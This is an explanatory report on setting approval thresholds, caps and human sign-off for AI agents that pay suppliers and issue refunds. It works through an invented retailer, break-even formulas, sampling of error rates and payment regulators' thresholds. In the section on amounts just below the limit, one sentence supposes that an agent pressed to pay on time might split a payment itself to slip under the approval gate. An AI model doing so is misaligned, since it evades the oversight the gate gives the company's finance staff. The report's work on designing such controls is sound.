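# Approval thresholds for AI systems that make payments, change payment terms or contact customers about financial disputes

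## What the software does with money, and what an approval gate is

Companies have begun to let AI agents handle their money. An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that chooses and carries out steps using tools such as a payment system or an email account. An agent with access to a company's invoices and bank connection can read a bill, work out whether the company owes the money, and pay it. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, a point at which an action stops until a person allows it. Typically, the agent needs approval only for payments above a set sum.

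Agents can now release money, change payment terms and contact customers about debts or disputes. Supplier payments, refunds and claim settlements each have a stated amount and are hard to undo, and mistakes usually cost the company that sent the money. Changing payment terms means altering the conditions of a debt, such as its due date, instalments, discount, credit limit or the account to be paid. No money moves that day, and the company can often restore the old terms until someone acts on the new ones, but a mistake can harm either side. A message to a customer about a debt or dispute has no monetary value of its own and cannot be unsent once read. The customer is the most exposed to a mistake, since they may pay a bill that was never due or drop a sound complaint. An approval gate based on monetary value therefore has much less to measure when an agent changes terms or contacts a customer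 than when it releases money.

The software can make a wrong payment, which means sending money the company should not have sent, sending the wrong amount or paying the wrong payee. It can also make a wrong refusal, where it withholds money from a person entitled to it or takes that money back. A gate on outgoing payments can stop wrong payments but not wrong refusals, because an agent that turns down a valid refund never tries to send any money.

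Fennick is an invented company used here as an example, and every figure about it is made up. It sells kitchenware online and also supplies about 600 restaurants and cafés in the United States on credit. Its agent pays about 2,000 supplier invoices a month, refunds shoppers who return goods, and writes to restaurants that fall behind on payments or dispute a bill.

### One invoice, from receipt to recall

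Fennick orders 300 pans at $28 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for $8,400. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account. It then codes the expense, which means assigning it to the right account in Fennick's ledger. Next, the agent matches the invoice, which means comparing it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The warehouse counted 280 pans, so Fennick owes $7,840. The agent reduces the payment and tells the supplier why.

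The next step is approval, when someone with the authority agrees that Fennick should pay. Release follows approval and is the step at which a payment leaves the payer's control. In this case, that happens when Fennick's bank sends the instruction onward. Settlement is the transfer of the money between the two banks, usually within a day or two.

An agent can do any of this work up to and including release. It is less clear how many companies let it. IFOL (2026), a professional body for people who run company finances, found that 19% of organisations used AI in accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers) and that a further 30% planned to within twelve months. IFOL ran the survey with SAP Concur, which sells software for this work, so the figures on demand deserve some caution. Among the organisations already using AI, 58% applied it to reading invoices, 49% to matching and approvals,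 and 40% to spotting duplicates or fraud. Because IFOL counted matching and approvals together, the 49% doesn't show how many firms let the software decide to pay. Many firms are far from that point, since 77% of organisations still typed invoices in by hand. But respondents also named approvals as the biggest bottleneck, which gives them a reason to take people out of that step. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, describes enterprises that already run some accounts-payable work from end to end with minimal human intervention.

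A mistake is easy to correct until the payment is released. Someone can delete the line from the payment run, or hold it for a day and call the supplier. After release, correcting it requires the cooperation of Fennick's own bank, the other bank and often whoever now has the money.

Suppose Fennick's finance manager approved $7,840 and the agent released $8,400 by mistake. Fennick pays through ACH, the network that US banks use for ordinary batches of transfers. *Reversals and Enforcement*, published by Nacha, which writes the network's rules, explains when a payment can be reversed. Fennick may send a reversal, an instruction to take the payment back, which must reach the supplier's bank within five banking days of settlement. The permitted grounds are a duplicate, a wrong receiver, a wrong amount, certain wrong dates and a few payroll cases. The reversal must be for the same amount as the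 original payment, so Fennick has to reverse the whole $8,400 and pay the $7,840 separately instead of taking back only the extra $560. The supplier's bank does not have to process the reversal, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), and may return it if the account no longer holds enough money.

All of those grounds concern errors in carrying out a payment. If the warehouse had miscounted instead, or a fraudster had invoiced Fennick for pans nobody ordered, the payment would still have matched the recipient, amount and date in Fennick's instruction. It is hard to see which of the permitted grounds would apply. Fennick's bank could still ask for the money back, since the rules described in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024) let it ask for any reason. The other bank must reply within ten banking days but can refuse. If it agrees, Fennick's bank must indemnify it.

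Victims of fraud have one more way to try to recover their money. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) sends the details of qualifying transfers to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account, as IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains. A freeze helps only if the money is still in the account, and it does not by itself return the money to the victim.

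An approval gate on payments belongs just before release, because delaying a payment by a day usually does little harm. Once the payment has been out for a day, getting the money back depends on other people.

### The second pair of eyes

Approval gates descend from controls that accountants used long before software existed. The broadest is separation of duties, which means dividing a task among several people so that no one person can both make an error (or commit a fraud) and hide it. In accounting, the usual division assigns four jobs to different people: authorising a transaction, holding the assets, keeping the records, and reconciling the records against what happened. Maker-checker applies the same idea to a single payment by barring whoever prepares it from also approving it. A cheque that needs two signatures is a familiar version.

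A second person costs time, and senior people's time costs most. Companies therefore draw up a table that gives each rank of employee a spending authority. Fennick's looked like this before the agent arrived:

| Role | May approve a single payment of |
|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Nothing (prepares payments only) |
| Accounts supervisor | Up to $5,000 |
| Finance manager | Up to $50,000 |
| Finance director | Any amount |

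If Fennick lists its new agent in the table with the same $5,000 limit as the supervisor, nobody will check the invoices for payments the agent approves a second time. The supervisor only saw payments that a clerk had prepared, but the agent prepares, codes and approves each payment itself. If it misreads the account number or mistakes a fake supplier for a real one, it will approve the payment based on the same error. The missing check is easy to overlook because the limit hasn't changed and the log still shows an approval.

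The change matters for fraud as well as for error. Before, a false invoice had to get past two people, and a dishonest clerk needed an accomplice or a careless supervisor. Now it has to get past only one program, and if one forgery works, all similar ones may well work too until someone notices. Fennick could formally restore maker-checker by adding a second agent to check the first, but this would protect less if both agents made the same mistakes. They quite possibly would if they were built on the same language model and read the same forged document.

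Under the old system, some supervisors approve whatever the clerk puts in front of them, so a checker's catch rate (the share of wrong actions the checker stops) has to be measured rather than assumed. Small companies often have no second person to spare, so they use compensating controls: transaction logs, reports of unusual items, and a later reconciliation by someone outside the process. Fennick can use all of these on its agent too, but most of them reveal a wrong payment only after it has been released.

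A 2026 article for companies' legal departments on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, urges them to check whether their approval thresholds and separation of duties account for a payment that no human initiated. It warns that controls built around a person clicking "approve" may need to be redesigned rather than simply extended to agents.

### Thresholds, limits, caps and sign-off

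People use the word "limit" for several different controls, and the differences matter when something goes wrong.

An approval threshold is the amount above which, or the condition under which, an action must pass the approval gate. Fennick sets its agent's threshold for supplier payments at $5,000, so the $7,840 payment for the pans waits for the finance manager, while the agent pays a $4,800 invoice for aprons without approval. The $5,000 figure is arbitrary for now. To set a defensible one, Fennick has to weigh the cost of reviewing payments against the losses that review prevents. A threshold can also be a condition that doesn't depend on the amount. For example, Fennick might require approval for the first payment to any new supplier, however small. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from four companies that sell payment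 technology discuss what should send a case to a person, and their answers include payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information.

A hard limit is a value the software cannot exceed even with a reviewer's approval. Fennick's is $50,000. If a $60,000 invoice arrives and the finance director is willing to pay it, she has to do so herself through the bank. This inconvenience is deliberate, because the protection from an approval threshold depends on its reviewers' judgment, while a hard limit still holds when a reviewer is tired, rushed or deceived.

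Neither control keeps a running total. A cumulative cap limits the total paid over a period, either to one payee or by one agent. Fennick allows its agent to send any one supplier up to $20,000 a week. Five invoices of $4,900 from one supplier in one week would each fall below the approval threshold, but the cap would stop the fifth payment. Fennick also keeps an allowlist, a list of payees the agent may pay, which restricts where a payment can go but not its size.

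The approval gate waits for human sign-off, which is a named person's decision to allow one specific action before it happens. This definition excludes some approvals and reviews that companies are tempted to count. A director's approval of the agent's written policy in January is not sign-off for a payment in June, because it doesn't address that specific payment. A manager's Monday morning review of last week's payments may be useful, but it happens too late to be sign-off. Approval through a shared "finance team" login doesn't count either, because nobody can establish afterwards who made the decision.

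These controls govern what an agent may do while it works as intended, but a company also needs a way to stop it. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents*, a trade article for finance chiefs, lists audit trails and instant revocation of an agent's permissions alongside transaction caps.

### How much firms have handed over

The best recent evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. The figures that follow come from DIGIT's report on the survey, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

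Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules were in use at 46% of firms, and agents that need human approval for certain actions at 22%, or about 23 firms. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. A firm may appear in more than one category.

No more than 9% of the financial firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. For automated customer communications, 16% already used agents, and 34% either did or planned to. Many of those messages presumably have nothing to do with debts or disputes. Even so, financial firms seem more willing to let an agent write to a customer than make a payment, and messages are the kind of action that a value threshold measures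 worst.

The results describe only the firms that took part and cannot be generalized to the whole sector, a caution that Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) repeats. They also have little bearing on a retailer like Fennick, whose supplier payments no financial supervisor oversees.

CIO Dive reports a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. Together, these figures imply about 58% of firms, compared with the regulators' 2%. The two surveys covered different firms, but a gap this wide probably has more to do with what each counted as autonomy. Fennick's own agent could be counted either way, because it pays a $4,800 invoice without anyone seeing it but does so under a threshold, a cap and an allowlist, which resemble the regulators' "predefined rules".

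The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that firms in the UK survey had stronger controls before deployment than after it. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Where nobody regularly monitors an agent's work, the approval gate may be the only point at which a person sees a payment before it is sent.

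## How a value threshold is set

Fennick took its $5,000 threshold from the supervisor's old spending limit, which had nothing to do with how often an agent gets a payment wrong.

### The break-even amount

Weighing the cost of a review against the loss it prevents takes five quantities. Fennick assumes the following values for its supplier payments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fennick's value |
|---|---|---|
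| A | Amount of the payment | Varies |
| p | Chance that the payment is wrong | 0.5% |
| u | Share of a wrong payment that Fennick cannot recover | 0.6 |
| r | The reviewer's catch rate | 0.7 |
| c | Cost of one review, including delay | $6 |

If the agent pays without review, Fennick expects to lose p·u·A on each payment. For the $4,800 apron invoice, that is 0.005 × 0.6 × $4,800, or $14.40. A reviewer stops a share r of the wrong payments, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − r)·p·u·A, or $4.32. The review costs $6, so the total with a reviewer is $10.32, about $4 less than without one.

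In general, a review prevents an expected loss of r·p·u·A and costs c. It pays for itself when

r·p·u·A > c

and dividing both sides by r·p·u gives the threshold:

threshold = c / (r·p·u)

With Fennick's values, the threshold is $6 / (0.7 × 0.005 × 0.6), or about $2,860. The old threshold of $5,000 was too high, because invoices between $2,860 and $5,000 weren't reviewed, even though reviewing them would have saved more than it cost on average.

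The $6 for c consists of $4 for five minutes of a manager's time, at $48 an hour, and $2 for delay. Delay costs almost nothing when an invoice is due in three weeks, but quite a lot when an early-payment discount expires tonight. Reviewers also stop some correct payments by mistake, and c should include the cost of those errors.

u has to reflect the size of the error in a payment, as well as how much of the money is recovered. When the agent overpaid for the pans, only $560 of the $8,400 it released was at risk, or about 7%. A payment to a fraudster can lose the whole sum. Fennick's 0.6 is an average over both kinds of error. A company whose errors are mostly small overpayments would have a much lower u, and so a higher threshold.

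The threshold responds to each input in proportion:

| Change from Fennick's values | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $2,860 |
| p doubles to 1% | $1,430 |
| u rises to 0.9 | $1,900 |
| c doubles to $12 | $5,710 |
| r halves to 0.35 | $5,710 |

Most of these are intuitive, since it makes sense to check more payments when errors are more common and fewer when each check costs more. The last row is less intuitive, because a worse reviewer leads to a higher threshold, so more payments go through without review.

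Without review, Fennick expects to lose $15 on a $5,000 invoice. A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong payments saves $10.50 of that for $6, while one who catches 35% saves $5.25, which is less than the review costs. Raising the threshold so that the weaker reviewer no longer checks these invoices saves money, but Fennick still expects to lose the full $15 on each one. Those payments then need some other control, such as a stricter automatic match against the purchase order or a phone call to the supplier. The 70% is an assumption until Fennick tests its reviewers. A reviewer who approves everything catches no wrong payments (r = 0), so no threshold can justify the review.

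The value of p can also vary widely between payments. Suppose that 3% of Fennick's first payments to new suppliers are wrong, but only 0.2% of its payments to long-standing suppliers. The formula then gives a threshold of about $480 for new suppliers and about $7,140 for long-standing ones. This is why a rule might send every first payment to a person, regardless of size. When p is high enough, almost any amount is worth checking, so the rule causes few unnecessary checks.

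### What stays below the line

Fennick's agent makes about 10,000 payments a month below the $2,860 threshold, of which 8,200 are refunds and 1,800 are supplier invoices. The average payment is $400. If 0.5% are wrong, that is 50 wrong payments a month, worth $20,000 in total. Fennick fails to recover 60% of that money, so it would lose about $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year, on payments that its approval gate is designed to let through.

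Reviewing them all would cost $60,000 a month and prevent $8,400 of losses. The threshold is therefore in the right place, even though $12,000 of losses remain.

Losses above the threshold are smaller. If the agent also prepares 200 invoices a month above $2,860, averaging $9,000, Fennick would expect to lose $5,400 on them without review. Reviewers would prevent $3,780 of that at a cost of $1,200, leaving $1,620 in losses. Fennick would therefore lose about seven times as much on payments that nobody checks as on those that wait for approval. A finance director who judges the agent by what turns up in the approval queue would miss most of the losses.

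Any check added for payments below the threshold has to cost very little per payment. A program that compares each new invoice with earlier ones and blocks duplicates costs almost nothing to run on 10,000 payments. If it removed a fifth of the wrong payments, it would save $2,400 a month. Human review of the same payments at $6 each would cost $60,000, more than it could save.

### Estimating the error rate

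Fennick can calculate c from salaries and u from its records of past recoveries. Estimating p is harder because nobody has noticed the wrong payments below the threshold, so the company has to look for them.

Fennick can estimate p, the share of the agent's payments that are wrong, by having someone check a random sample of them against the order, the delivery record and the supplier's details. Suppose it checks 600 payments and finds no errors. p could still be above zero, but a high p is implausible. If p were 0.5%, each payment would have a 99.5% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 600 were correct would be 0.995^600, or about 4.9%, and lower still if p were higher. The sample therefore gives an upper bound on p of about 0.5% with 95% confidence, which means that if p were above that bound, a sample with no errors would turn up less than one time in twenty.

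When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of payments checked. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Fennick would have to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors.

Finding a few errors raises the bound quickly:

| Wrong payments found in 600 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound on p | Threshold using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% | $2,860 |
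| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% | $1,810 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% | $1,360 |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% | $1,110 |

Using the upper bound in the formula is deliberately cautious. An agent with a clean sample of 600 probably has an error rate well below 0.5%, so Fennick reviews more payments than it needs to. This extra review is due to limited evidence and shrinks as the sample grows. If Fennick's 0.5% comes from a clean sample, the $12,000 monthly loss is also closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

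To set a threshold for supplier invoices, Fennick should sample 600 invoices. If it instead draws 600 payments at random from all 10,000 below the threshold, about 490 will be refunds and only about 110 will be invoices. Even if that sample contains no errors, the error rate for invoices could be nearly 3%, which would support a threshold of only about $500. Measuring wrong refusals requires a separate sample, drawn from the refunds the agent turned down.

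The checking also has to be more accurate than ordinary review. If the checker misses 30% of wrong payments, a clean result bounds p at about 0.7% instead of 0.5%. A thorough check might take fifteen minutes per payment, so the sample would cost $7,200. This is far more than the $6 cost of a single review, but Fennick pays it only once for each sample and uses the result for every payment.

It also matters that Fennick sets the sample size in advance and accepts the result. Suppose it instead responded to each error by fixing the apparent cause and drawing another 600, until a sample came back clean. If the true error rate stayed at 0.5%, about one sample in twenty would be clean by luck. Fennick would eventually get a clean sample this way, but that sample would not justify 95% confidence.

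### When an old sample stops counting

The bound covers a payment made next month only if it comes from the same process as the 600 payments. That process can change in at least three common ways.

The model may change, possibly through a routine update from a software vendor, without anyone at Fennick deciding to change it. Language models differ in how often they make mistakes and which kinds they make, so a clean sample from one model provides little evidence about its replacement.

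The task can also change while the software stays the same. For example, Fennick might start buying from Italian factories that invoice in euros and use a comma instead of a decimal point, and none of the 600 sampled invoices had that format.

The hardest change to handle is in how other people behave. The agent may misread invoices at a fairly steady rate, but fraudsters adjust to what works. If no one tried to defraud Fennick during the sample month, the clean result is no evidence of how the agent would treat a forgery. Anyone who finds a forgery that works will send more. Ten successful forgeries a month among 1,800 invoices would add more than half a percentage point to p, which would roughly halve the right threshold. Fraudulent payments are also harder to recover, so u would rise and the threshold would fall further.

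Fennick can't solve this problem by sampling in advance. It can treat a sample as out of date whenever the model or the task changes, keep checking a smaller random sample every month, and lower the threshold while it investigates a rise in errors.

### Raising the threshold in stages

A new agent has no record, so Fennick would do best to start by sending every payment to a person and let the threshold rise as the evidence builds up. With no errors in n checked payments, the bound on p is about 3/n. Putting this into the formula gives

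threshold = c·n / (3·r·u)

so the threshold a company can defend grows in proportion to the number of payments it has checked without finding an error.

| Payments checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $480 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,430 |
| 600 | 0.5% | $2,860 |
| 1,050 | 0.29% | $5,000 |

By this reckoning Fennick's original $5,000 was a claim that it had about 1,050 clean payments behind it. It had none.

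The evidence should come from payments of the size that the next stage would release, because large invoices tend to have more lines and part-deliveries than small ones and attract more effort from fraudsters. If Fennick receives about 100 invoices a month between $2,860 and $5,000, it needs more than ten months to collect 1,050 of them. Reviewers already see these invoices, so collecting much of the data takes no extra work, though Fennick should have someone recheck a portion to find out what the reviewers missed.

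The executives PYMNTS interviewed support the general approach, since they want employees to assess a system's performance before widening its permissions. The article doesn't give a sample size or an acceptable error rate, which are the details a company most needs.

A company should not use the formula to set thresholds above a certain amount, because the formula works with average losses. It treats one loss of $30,000 as equal to a hundred losses of $300, though a small company may survive the hundred small losses more easily. By the formula, 10,500 clean payments would justify letting the agent release $50,000 on its own. Fennick instead bases its hard limit of $50,000 on how large a single loss it could bear, so a longer clean record is no reason to raise the limit.

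### Two kinds of limit at Allianz

Allianz, the German insurer, has published one of the limits it uses. Since July 2025, its Project Nemo system has processed Australian households' claims under AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) describes the system's seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent handles data security. Others confirm that the policy covers spoiled food, compare the claim with weather records, check for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises all of this for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says payout decisions "are never automated".

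According to that description, a person approved every payment and the AUD 500 limit determined only which claims the agents prepared, so the limit wasn't an approval threshold.

A second account, Allianz's March 2026 *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, describes the human role differently. Potential rejections now go to experienced claims handlers. Employees are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations, and managers use dashboards that compare its outputs with the outcomes of claims. The account does not mention a person deciding each payout. Allianz may have described the same process in less detail, or it may have begun to pay approved claims automatically. If it now pays them automatically, AUD 500 has become a real approval threshold, and payment for a claim approved in error can reach the customer's account before anyone has seen the claim.

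According to the same account, customers ask for no more than AUD 500 in 95% of cases. This suggests that Allianz based the limit on the usual size of claims and not on a measured error rate. Suppose a review costs AUD 10 and catches 70% of wrong payouts, and Allianz recovers nothing once it has paid. Under the formula, reviewing AUD 500 claims then saves money only if more than about 3% of them are wrong. For the AUD 250 claim that Allianz uses as its example, the figure is nearly 6%. Allianz hasn't given an error rate in either account, so an outsider can't tell whether reviewing these claims would save money.

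Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no human involvement and paid simple ones within a few hours. Software reads the vet's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number against the policy, and refers the case to a person if the result is uncertain. Allianz doesn't mention an amount, so the approval threshold seems to depend on the software's level of uncertainty rather than the value of the claim.

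This has an advantage over a value limit because it is meant to pick out the payments with a high p directly, but it depends on the software being uncertain when it is wrong. If the software is confident and wrong, the payment goes through and only a later check can find the mistake. In a Q&A from March 2026, Allianz says that staff regularly check samples of these automatic payouts, which is how a company would estimate p, but it gives no results. Allianz also describes employees there as "the final decisionmakers", which is hard to reconcile with the half of pet claims that are paid without an employee deciding them first. Staff can overrule a decision afterwards, but they have not approved the payment before it is made.

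### Thresholds that regulators set

Payment regulators have dealt with a similar trade-off for years with a different check, authentication, which establishes that the person making a payment is entitled to use the account. It can't show that the amount is right or that the payee is honest. It stops some wrong payments but takes time, so regulators have had to decide how large a payment can be before authentication becomes compulsory.

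EU law requires what it calls strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must supply two independent proofs from among something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone or card) and something they are (a fingerprint). Exemptions allow a payment firm to skip this step, and the one for remote payments, such as online purchases, ties the permitted amount to the firm's own fraud record. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) gives the maximum fraud rates:

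| Largest payment without strong authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm whose card fraud rate is 0.05% can exempt card payments up to €250. To exempt payments up to €500, it has to cut that rate to 0.01%. The European Commission adopted these limits in November 2017. By March 2025 the EU was replacing this part of its payments law, so a firm should confirm the limits before relying on them.

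The numbers largely fit the break-even formula. If c, r and u stay fixed, the threshold multiplied by the error rate should be constant. For credit transfers, it is 2.5 cents at €500 and €250, and 1.5 cents at €100. The card figures are less regular, at 5, 15 and 13 cents. The Commission doesn't explain in the annex how it chose the numbers, so the fit may be partly luck. For Fennick's supplier payments, the equivalent figure is about $14, mainly because five minutes of a manager's time costs far more than a customer's fingerprint check.

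Measuring the fraud rate over a recent period avoids some of the problems with an old sample. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains in a published answer that firms calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days, and that they needed a low enough rate before they could use the exemption. The UK inherited these rules when it left the EU. According to *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a paper by the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK firm that exceeds the maximum rate must tell the regulator and stop using the exemption until it has brought its fraud rate back down.

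Payment firms learn about much of their fraud without sampling, because cardholders tend to complain when a stranger spends their money. Fennick lacks this advantage because a supplier it overpays has less reason to report the error.

The measure can also hide a high fraud rate among exempt payments because, as EBA states in another answer, it must cover payments made both with and without strong authentication. If a firm exempts a tenth of its card payments by value, and fraud runs at 0.08% among those and 0.002% among the rest, the overall rate is 0.0098%. That is just inside the limit for €500 payments, although fraud among the exempt payments is eight times the limit. Firms must also assess the risk of each exempt payment as it happens, which should make such a wide gap less likely. Similarly, if a company measures one error rate across all its agent's work, thousands of easy refunds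 can hide a problem with invoices.

India's rules on recurring payments cover a case closer to an agent that pays bills. Once a customer authorises a business to collect recurring payments, such as a subscription, later payments go out without the customer doing anything. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April 2026, each recurring payment of up to ₹15,000 can go through without extra authentication. The limit was previously ₹5,000, according to the bank's *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions*.

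For insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, the limit is ₹100,000. The rules don't give a reason for the difference. Under the formula, a limit nearly seven times higher makes sense if these payments are much less likely to go wrong or much easier to recover, which is plausible when the money goes to an established financial institution. It would also make sense if interrupting them does more harm, because a customer who misses a request to authenticate an insurance premium could lose their cover.

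Several of India's safeguards don't depend on the amount. The first payment under any authorisation needs extra authentication, and so does any change to the authorisation. The customer's bank or card issuer must also give notice at least 24 hours before most payments, stating the business, the amount and the reason, and the customer can opt out. Review takes very little effort, since a customer who recognises the payment can ignore the message. But unlike with an approval gate, the payment goes ahead if the customer never reads the message.

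The UK has moved away from fixed amounts for contactless payments, in which a customer taps a card without entering a PIN. The usual limit rose from £30 to £45 in 2020 and to £100 in 2021, Finextra reports. Alongside the £100 limit, the rules required a PIN after a running total of £300 or five taps in a row. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) removed these limits from 19 March 2026. A payment firm may now skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk.

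The FCA first considered requiring firms to meet maximum fraud rates, which would have been closer to the EU's model for remote payments. The FCA's *Quarterly Consultation CP25/24* (2025) reports that several firms and organisations asked for no maximum rate, or only a "soft" one, so that smaller firms and newcomers could use the exemption. The final rule sets no maximum rate, but firms must still monitor their payments. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a firm is letting through payments that don't qualify.

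The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) reports that 84% of public respondents opposed the change, many because they feared more fraud. The regulator went ahead partly because it expected most firms to keep the £100 limit for the time being, and so far that seems right. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, still lists limits of £100 for a single payment and £300 for a running total, and tells customers that most won't see an immediate change. Most large high-street banks let customers choose their own limit, but the industry estimates that fewer than 1% of those who could do so have. A default limit can evidently last long after it stops being mandatory, which is a reason for a company to work out its agent's threshold before switching the agent on.

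The FCA also argued that a bank that sets its limit too high bears most of the cost itself, because it must normally reimburse a customer whose card a thief has used. Fennick is in the same position when its agent makes a wrong payment, which is why the formula works. But when the agent refuses a valid refund, the shopper bears the loss, and none of c, p, u or r includes it.

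## What a limit on single payments misses

An approval threshold applies to each payment separately, so large losses can build up from payments below Fennick's $2,860 threshold. One fault may repeat across thousands of small payments, someone may split a large payment into small ones, or people who want money may learn the limit and ask for slightly less. The break-even formula doesn't account for these cases because it assumes that wrong payments occur at a steady rate wherever the threshold is set.

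### One fault in thousands of refunds

An online retailer about eleven times Fennick's size might have an agent that issues 3,000 refunds a day, averaging $60, and require a person to approve any refund above $500. One Thursday somebody updates the refund rule, and the agent starts refunding a $40 delivery charge that shoppers never paid. A shopper who returns a $60 saucepan now gets $100. By Sunday night the retailer has overpaid 12,000 refunds by $40 each, a total of $480,000. Few shoppers will complain about being overpaid, and the approval queue looks the same on Monday as it did a week earlier because no overpayment pushed a refund above $500.

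At Fennick, which makes about 270 refunds a day, the same fault would cost roughly $44,000 in four days, more than three times the $12,000 a month that Fennick expects to lose below its threshold. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because it would have to fall to the size of an ordinary refund for a person to see many of the wrong ones. At $6 a review, checking all 3,000 of the larger retailer's daily refunds would cost $18,000 a day.

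Fennick's error rate of 0.5% is an average. It could come from about 50 wrong payments every month, or from nearly two years without an error followed by four days in which every refund is wrong. Both patterns lead to the same threshold, but in the second case, a sample of 600 payments from any month before those four days would contain no errors.

Software repeats the same mistake more consistently than a group of clerks does, and agents built on language models can too. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks. In a typical task, the agent had a few cents to buy share prices and company filings from several sellers, and then had to calculate an answer and submit an expense report. The payments were real transfers of a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The sellers were simulated, and some quoted more than their listed price, delivered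 the wrong item or asked for payment twice.

Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. The main fault was paying twice in 55 of those failures and paying above the listed price in another 55. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. A dishonest seller can keep sending the same request to an agent that pays each time, without any single charge being large enough to exceed the limit.

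In one task, both agents had already bought a filing for a tenth of a cent when the seller asked for the money again. Sonnet paid and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and passed, although it spent more in total. The grading therefore measures whether an agent keeps track of what it has paid for, which a company with larger sums at stake would want to know.

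Three models (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. That is a good result, but with only 80 tasks, the upper bound on the error rate is just under 4% by the rule of thumb for clean samples. That would support a threshold of only about $380 at Fennick. The rate in ordinary work may be far lower, because many of the tasks contained traps. The test can't show whether it is, since the budgets were tiny and each model tried each task only once. The researchers also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which all 12 models ran, so someone without a stake in the product should repeat the test.

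### Amounts that stop just short of the limit

If Fennick owes a supplier $8,400, the supplier can send three invoices for $2,800 each. If each invoice matches part of the purchase order, the agent pays all three and the finance manager sees none of them. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a delivery that arrives in three parts produces the same invoices. The agent might also split the payment itself if it were told to pay suppliers on time and the approval gate kept holding the full amount.

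US federal rules forbid employees with government purchase cards from splitting a purchase to stay under a spending limit. Jackson Kelly's *Short Take*, a law firm's note on an audit of these cards, gives the example of a cardholder who buys $5,000 of office furniture in two charges to stay under a $3,000 limit. Possible split purchases are easier to find than to investigate. In Prince George's County Council's *Purchasing Card Program* (2025), auditors in Maryland reported 123 possible split purchases in one year and reviewed 13 of them.

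Economists can measure how strongly a limit affects spending by comparing the number of purchases just below it with the number expected if amounts were distributed smoothly. An excess is called bunching. It can be hard to tell how much of the bunching is due to the limit, because limits are often round numbers and buyers also like round numbers.

Data from Colombia can help separate the effect of a purchasing limit from the tendency of prices to fall on round numbers. The limit below which a public body may use a quick purchasing procedure depends on its budget and changes every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, matched about 512,000 purchases from 2015 to 2026 to each buyer's limit for that year. They found 49,631 more purchases than expected in the last 5% below the small-purchase limit, and this excess made up 86% of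 all purchases in that range. The excess disappeared when they used the previous year's limit instead.

Splitting explains little of the excess just below the limit. Purchases there were no more likely than other small purchases to have a second purchase of similar goods by the same body within 45 days, though they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier. Trimming somewhat larger purchases to fit can account for about a third of the excess, judging by how many purchases are missing just above the limit. Buyers may have moved some of the rest into the quick procedure from other routes. A company that looks only for split invoices would miss most of this behaviour.

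Colombian bodies must hold an open tender for purchases above a higher limit. Purchases that stayed below it drew 3.5 bidders on average, against 7 for those just above, and the buyers obtained smaller discounts. Avoiding the limit may not have caused these differences, because buyers who avoid it may differ in other ways. Colombian law also lets a buyer enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the contracts that had avoided the limit ended up above it. Approval software should catch such increases too. If Fennick's agent pays a $2,800 invoice in March and a $900 "freight adjustment" to it in April, the software should compare the total with the threshold.

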